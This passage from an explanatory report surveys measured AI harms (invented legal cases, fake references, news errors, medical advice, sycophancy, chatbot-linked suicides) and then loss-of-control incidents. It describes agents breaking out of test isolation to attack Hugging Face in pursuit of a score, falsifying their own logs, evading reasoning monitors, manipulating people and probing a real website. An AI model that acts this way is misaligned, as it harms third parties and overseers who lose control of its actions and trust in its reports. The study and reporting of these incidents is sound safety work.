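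However, many people don't use the newest models, and some rely on specialised products they assume are safer. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of cases, even though they look up real documents before answering.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Since April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of similar cases. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits errors that nobody noticed.

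By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Fortune (2026) reported in May that such cases had risen from two or three a month to about five a day in roughly a year. But Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models.

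The real fall is probably smaller, because he keeps finding older cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 at the end of December 2025. He seems to have added more than 200 earlier cases since then, and only 86 late additions would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first. Courts also take weeks or months to respond to a filing, so a change in the figures is weak evidence about the models lawyers are using today.

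Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in the American cases. Invented cases made up 53 per cent of the errors, misdescriptions of real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. In 60 per cent of the court cases, the person responsible had no lawyer. Recorded fines totalled just over $1.15 million, less than a single victim in the FBI's fraud figures can lose in a year.

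Fines are a poor measure of the harm, though, because some of it falls on people who never used AI. Charlotin's database includes a criminal case in Georgia in which a prosecutor and a judge both relied on invented precedents, and the state's supreme court threw out the judge's order. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award for a similar reason.

"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. The errors he can count are few compared with the tens of millions of new cases that American courts alone receive each year, but it is harder to be confident about the errors he can't count. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but that check won't catch a misleading summary of a real case or a bad argument. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's warning that the risks of AI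 in litigation now go beyond hallucinations. If the models make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, the database could record fewer cases while the harm stays the same.

### Invented references in research

Scientific papers have a similar problem, but it has not declined recently. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers. They found suspicious references in about 6 of every 10,000 papers from 2023 and 23 of every 10,000 from early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspicious references and confirmed that 86 per cent were fictitious.

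*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a much larger number, conservatively estimating 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone from an audit of 111 million references. Taken at face value, that is at least one in every 760 references checked, about thirty times the rate Topaz's team found. The two audits used different collections of papers, and Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI, the digital identifier that publishers give to articles. Invented references often lack one, so the smaller figure probably misses many.

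Invented references are increasing even though the newest models hardly ever invent them. Topaz attributes this to more researchers using language models, including older ones. A paper published in early 2026 may also have spent a year in review. Neither audit can prove that AI wrote a particular reference, because people make mistakes too, but Yin found more invented references in papers whose wording showed signs of AI.

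### News answers

People who ask AI about the news usually have no judge or reviewer to correct what they read. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 per cent, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Major factual errors, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 per cent of answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

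Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 17 per cent, if each assistant answered the same number of questions. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with these assistants for an audience and want regulators to act. But 20 per cent is a high rate of factual errors even if the journalists were strict.

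A BBC study from February 2025 had found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers about the BBC's own stories, so the assistants may have improved somewhat between the two rounds. Both rounds tested assistants that are now old, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 would do. They also counted errors in answers but didn't measure what readers believed afterwards. Only 7 per cent of people who follow news online were using AI assistants for it, which limited the harm, though 15 per cent of those under 25 were.

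### Medical advice

One large experiment did measure what people decided. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems they might have at home, and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

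When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The researchers searched the conversations to find out where the correct answers had gone:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
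| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

So about a quarter of the correct answers were lost during the conversations, before the participants decided anything. Participants often left out important symptoms, and in 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

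Participants left out about half of the remaining correct answers when they wrote down their conclusions, so they were hardly trusting the models blindly. But the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were relevant, and participants lacked the knowledge to choose between them.

The participants who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming relevant conditions, compared with those who used the models. The groups did about equally well on the more important question of what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly. So the models didn't help people decide, but the trial doesn't show that they made the decisions worse.

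All three models are old now, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. But developers would have to test that on people, because when Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated patients did better than the human participants. Scores on medical exam questions also poorly predicted how well people did with the model. Some scores were above 80 per cent where people using the model succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time.

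### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent.

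People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Bean and his co-authors cite a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it. Both did worse than the AI alone, so the radiologists with AI would have done better by accepting every suggestion. People find it hard to tell which suggestions to accept, partly because a model usually words its false statements as confidently as its true ones. One participant in the medical trial explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

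Experts in AI also miss its errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a book on how AI reshapes reality, which contained several invented or misattributed quotations, and a reporter on AI who lost his job over quotations that AI had made up. Checking every answer can take as much time as the tool saved, so people under pressure skip it. Axios also cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers neglected to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

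This fits a 2000 study in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people using an automated aid made fewer such mistakes when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's suggestion also helps. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think first reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But participants liked those designs least, which gives companies that sell assistants a reason not to use them. Accountability isn't a complete remedy either, since lawyers answer to judges for what they file and hundreds have still cited invented cases.

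### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers don't have to want it. They usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

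Suppose people prefer the more flattering of two otherwise similar answers 60 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score the flattering answer 0.41 higher. This bonus is small, but the language model can get it in every conversation, so further training may make the model flatter people far more than 60 per cent of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything. The company later said that a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had weakened other training that limited sycophancy.

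Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested what flattery does to people. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was not. Afterwards they rated their own position and the model on seven-point scales. These are the effects of the sycophantic model:

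| Rating | Effect |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.51 |
| Quality of the model's response | +0.38 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.51 |
| Trust in the model's performance | +0.30 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.31 |

Because the researchers assigned the models at random, this is good evidence that flattery caused the difference. However, people reported their intentions just after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Some may also have been in the right. Still, the effect on belief is large, and the last four rows show a commercial problem, because users preferred and trusted the model that made them less willing to repair the conflict.

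Queen and Zou found that newer models had mostly stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenged it, but that their tendency to match praise to the user's preference had grown stronger. Developers can easily test whether a model gives up a correct sum, but they have no answer key for the quality of a user's poem.

### Emotional dependence and deaths

Weizenbaum's secretary confided in ELIZA although she knew it was a program, and many people now confide in chatbots the same way. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

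In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These numbers measure how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, not how many are in distress because of it. In an American government survey for 2022, about 1.5 per cent of adults said they had made a plan for suicide in the past year. A yearly figure and a weekly one aren't directly comparable, but any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. Whether ChatGPT harms them depends on how it responds. OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted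 91 per cent of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

Several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use.

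That month, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and by then no court had ruled on what caused the harm in any of these cases.

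The chat records can establish much of what the chatbots wrote, but causation depends on what would have happened without the chatbot, which the records can't show. A court may not need to know this for certain, since in California it is usually enough that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. A verdict for the Raines would be strong evidence about one death, but it wouldn't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

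Evidence on larger groups is mostly correlational. In a four-week study of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined the chatbots' side of such conversations and found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but still did both to a substantial degree. The researchers also tested one version through the API twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. A regulator's approval based on a single test could therefore soon be out of date.

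Chatbots can help people too. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers built to treat mental illness, participants with depression reported an average reduction in symptoms of 51 per cent, a much larger improvement than in the control group. But the control group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from getting any attention at all. Clinicians also monitored the conversations. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports deserve the same caution as the families' allegations, because nobody knows what the students would have done without the app.

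There is experimental evidence that flattery changes people's judgments and that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve depression. We don't know whether ordinary chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent. Developers don't need to know this before they stop chatbots from discussing methods of suicide or reinforcing delusions, since a chatbot can be good company without doing either.

### Do better models reduce the harm?

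Better models make fewer errors, but people may check them less. If people act on $N$ answers, a share $e$ of the answers is wrong, people catch a share $c$ of the errors, and each missed error does harm $h$ on average, the total harm is

$$H=N\,e\,(1-c)\,h$$

Suppose a new model makes a fifth as many errors as the old one:

| | Error rate | Errors caught | Missed errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
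| Old model | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| New model, same checking | 2% | 90% | 2 |
| New model, less checking | 2% | 40% | 12 |

In this invented example, people would do just as badly with the new model if they caught only half of its errors, and worse if they also used it for more answers or for more important decisions.

People may check a model's output less as it improves. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who monitored an automated system while doing other work missed many more of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The errors that remain in a better model are also likely to be harder to spot, because developers will have removed the obvious ones first.

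Software can avoid this problem by looking up every case in a brief or every reference in a paper, regardless of how attentive the author is or how much they trust the model. Models that flagged uncertain answers would also help, because people could focus their limited attention on those. Invented citations should therefore become rarer, and Charlotin's figures may already show the start of this decline in the courts.

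It is less certain that better models would reduce the harm from medical advice. A better model could ask about symptoms people forget to mention, but people would still have to judge its answer, and a patient who has had many good answers may not question a bad one. The harm from flattery could well grow as models improve, because users trust a flattering model more and come back to it, and a more capable model can flatter more convincingly.

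## How near loss of control is

In 2025, experts broadly agreed that no existing AI system was capable of escaping human control. A system that did escape could do harm even if nobody believed what it said, unlike fraud and false answers, which do harm through the people who believe them.

### Two assessments from 2025

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarised what more than 100 participants from 11 countries agreed on after a conference that April. On loss of control, it quoted the International AI Safety Report, which found "broad consensus that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to pose this risk". Experts disagreed about the next several years, with some calling loss of control implausible and others calling it likely. The paper also listed abilities a system could use to undermine human control, such as planning and acting alone, evading oversight,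 persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. It reported growing evidence of all these abilities but described them as still too weak for this.

El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the case that AI will cause human extinction depends on sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness", and misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct. He wrote that nobody had observed any of these by the end of November 2025, that people had devised every major advance of the previous three years, and that experiments in self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. Progress was also getting more expensive. The yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research rose nearly fivefold between 2020 and 2025.

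That exam is a poor measure of slowing progress, because nobody can score more than 100 per cent, and a model that already scores 88 cannot gain another 16 points. El Louadi's main argument has a different weakness. He thinks that sixty years without an "intelligence explosion" should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe soon. By Bayes' rule, evidence $E$ changes the odds on a hypothesis $H$ like this:

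$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

No AI has yet improved itself explosively. If every system so far has been below the level of ability at which this might happen, we would have seen no explosion whether or not one happens above that level. The record so far then leaves the odds of an explosion above that level unchanged. It does count against the view that the explosion would come at the level AI had reached by 2025. Anyone who waited to observe lethal misalignment before worrying about it would have waited too long.

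His claim about strategic behaviour was the first to look doubtful. According to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, researchers working on an Alibaba agent called ROME noted in December 2025 that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use it to break in and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though unintentionally. Of the 898 tasks, 198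 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

Agents had been bypassing their isolation for two months. On 12 May, during training, one left a note asking others for a missing file, and two weeks later another agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board the agents had been using, and restarted the tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

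METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest count. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the new board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

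On 11 July roughly 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face, where many developers store their models and data. More than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test material to a public page. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

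The attack shrank before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut the others out. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the runs, and on 20 July it worked out that its own agents had carried out the attack.

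### What the agents were after

METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks properly, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they got each one. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents were after a passing score. They were also mistaken, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the whole attack gained them nothing. ("Wanted" and "believed" here summarise what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour.)

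An agent's pursuit of its own score does not explain all of its behaviour. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", which OpenAI suspects spread from training in which agents were meant to collaborate. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company without authorisation, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

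The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of which came from small tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, they said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

METR's investigators acknowledge how much they may have missed. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though other copies of that model had joined the attack. They could not question the main model. Their inquiry stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the agents' motives in the following week, when the agents took over part of OpenAI's own network.

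Nothing suggests that, in the period METR studied, the agents wanted to escape control for its own sake. This is only partly reassuring, because the theory of instrumental convergence predicts that systems will gather resources even for ordinary goals. The July agents gathered passwords, computing power and each other's help to score points in a test.

People who fear imitation more than superintelligence can claim part of this as support. Dennett warned about clueless machines, and an agent that attacks a company for points it could already have had is clueless about something important. But Dennett and Marcus worried mostly about access that people give to machines, and these agents took access that nobody had given them. The agents also found and exploited several flaws that nobody had known about, which counts against the idea that an imitator's plans would fail at the first obstacle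 nobody had written about. However, nobody was opposing them for most of those days, and they did not get back in after Hugging Face shut them out.

### Would ordinary safeguards have been enough?

OpenAI has good evidence that its omissions made the attack possible. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. It also had not used its software for monitoring models' written reasoning in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

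Making breakouts a hundred times rarer may still not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose one agent in 100 would break out without the safeguards, and one in 10,000 with them. In a test with 20,000 agents, we would still expect two to break out, and in July a single agent's message board was enough to start the collaboration.

Monitoring may also get less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In an article published on 3 December and summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI warns that stronger models notice artificial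 tests and adjust their behaviour. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse in real work. But in one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

AI models have also become more persistent. OpenAI wrote in July that its earlier models stopped when they hit a barrier and went back to the user, whereas a new one often kept trying. Developers want agents that keep working on difficult jobs, but the same persistence makes them less likely to stop when they meet a restriction.

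### Other incidents

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its own security tests, in which somebody had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after it tried and failed to abort, and an internal model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

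The UK AI Security Institute found in August that models from two companies had used social engineering, or manipulating people, to achieve their goals. It recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In October the research company Trajectory Labs asked AI agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Nobody told them to attack anything. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, and posed as its staff. Over three hours, Epoch AI counted 36,411 requests to a test page it had set up and more than 200 attempts to open its evaluation records. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

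OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent, after a reset of its working memory, had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI thinks training meant to make models resist malicious instructions may have caused the behaviour, but isn't sure.

| Incident | Evidence of a goal of escaping control | Pursuit of an assigned result | Human error |
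|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None in the period METR studied | The main motive | Ignored warnings and missing safeguards |
| Anthropic's four cases | None reported | Yes, in security tests | The main cause, since the models should have been offline |
| UK institute's 19 actions | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Epoch AI's website | None reported | Yes, an impossible one | An order never to give up |
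| Email scripts | Unexplained | None apparent | Possibly a side effect of training |

The fourth column most supports the view that careless organisations are the present danger. An engineer can disconnect a cable, and a better-designed test would let the models report that a task is impossible. But the errors mattered only because the models were capable enough to do so much with them. A language model from 2023 with the same mistaken internet connection would probably have achieved nothing. The UK institute's findings are also hard to attribute to a mistaken connection.

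### Counting losses of control

Stuart Russell told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that OpenAI's agents had taken over much of the company's computing infrastructure. California sued OpenAI the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

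None of the incidents above meets the narrower definition, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI stopped its agents within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and in its account OpenAI does not mention any copy of the model leaving its computers. But it had gone eleven days without control of the agents because it did not realise there was anything to stop.

Counts of incidents are a poor guide to the trend. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reports of such cases, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face came in the middle of that period and probably made people more likely to notice and report other cases, which could easily explain the 8 per cent increase. Disclosure rules also add to the count. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses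 six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) notes that those six were the first reports under a new framework.

### The pauses

After the July attack OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned runs for longer. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that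 takes more effort.

The public has had to rely mostly on OpenAI's word that its repairs were adequate. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In November it agreed to give METR and three other outside evaluators much deeper access.

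The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training when it chooses. But OpenAI alone decided when to end each one, and together they lasted less than a month, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two might be needed.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how much an agent can do without help. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success on the same tasks:

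$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. A model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a test in March 2026.

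A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily be trusted with two days' work. If $b$ is 1, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of less than ten minutes. The tasks used to measure the horizon also have clear goals and no opponents, whereas a system trying to escape control would face people trying to stop it.

Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January figures implied a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but in March it corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since estimated a doubling time of about four months. If horizons were 16 hours in March 2026, they would reach one working month (167 hours) in January 2027 by doubling every 89 days, in spring 2027 by doubling every four months, or in early 2028 by doubling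 every seven. Nobody can yet check which rate is closest, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The fastest forecasts depend on AI improving AI. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role in it. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but people had helped with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

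In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined that threshold as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the next threshold, "Critical", is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep that up for months.

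Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. This is less surprising than it may seem. If AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, the speedup $S$ would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the true speedup could be higher, but people still have to wait for computers to run experiments and spend time checking the results.

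El Louadi was therefore still right in late 2026 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement without people. His reason has weakened, because people no longer do nearly all the work. The pace could also change quickly. Under the formula, if AI does its share instantly, doing 50 per cent of the work doubles the speed and doing 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast.

### Forecasts of different events

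Published forecasts of advanced AI are decades apart, partly because they predict different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, mid-2025 | AI starts to improve itself | 2027 to 2035 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
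| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The earlier of its two forecast dates is for when a single system passes a fairly easy Turing test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game. That date depends partly on someone running all four tests. The later date is for when a system, among other things, passes a two-hour Turing test with expert judges and directs a robot to assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics would delay it.

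The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict, and its superforecasters are people with excellent forecasting records. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition doesn't require robots, but a single occupation in which AI lags could delay the date by years. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 was conditional on that agreement, so their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

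Differing definitions do not explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI to become superintelligent soon afterwards, and few people who believed that would choose 2050 for AGI. Ten years of preparation would have to start by 2040 if superintelligence arrived with AGI in 2050, but by 2022 if it arrived with the first general AI system, which Metaculus forecasts for 2032.

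None of these is a forecast of loss of control, which could happen before general AI or never. Smaller accidents can happen without general AI, as when OpenAI lost track of hundreds of agents running on a model that nobody had called AGI.

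## How to weigh measured harm against uncertain catastrophe

Nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Economists often compare such a danger with present harm by multiplying how bad each possible outcome would be, $h_i$, by its probability, $p_i$, and adding up the results:

$$E=\sum_i p_i\,h_i$$

Under the expected-value method, a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. Many people who worry about extinction rely on this method.

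### Fraud against extinction

Government economists use the value of a statistical life to compare stolen money with deaths. The EPA, America's environmental regulator, explains it with an example of 100,000 people who would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

Current official values are higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as most recently updated, gives $14.2 million for 2025. For the health department, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.0 million for the same year, with a range of $6.5 million to $21.3 million.

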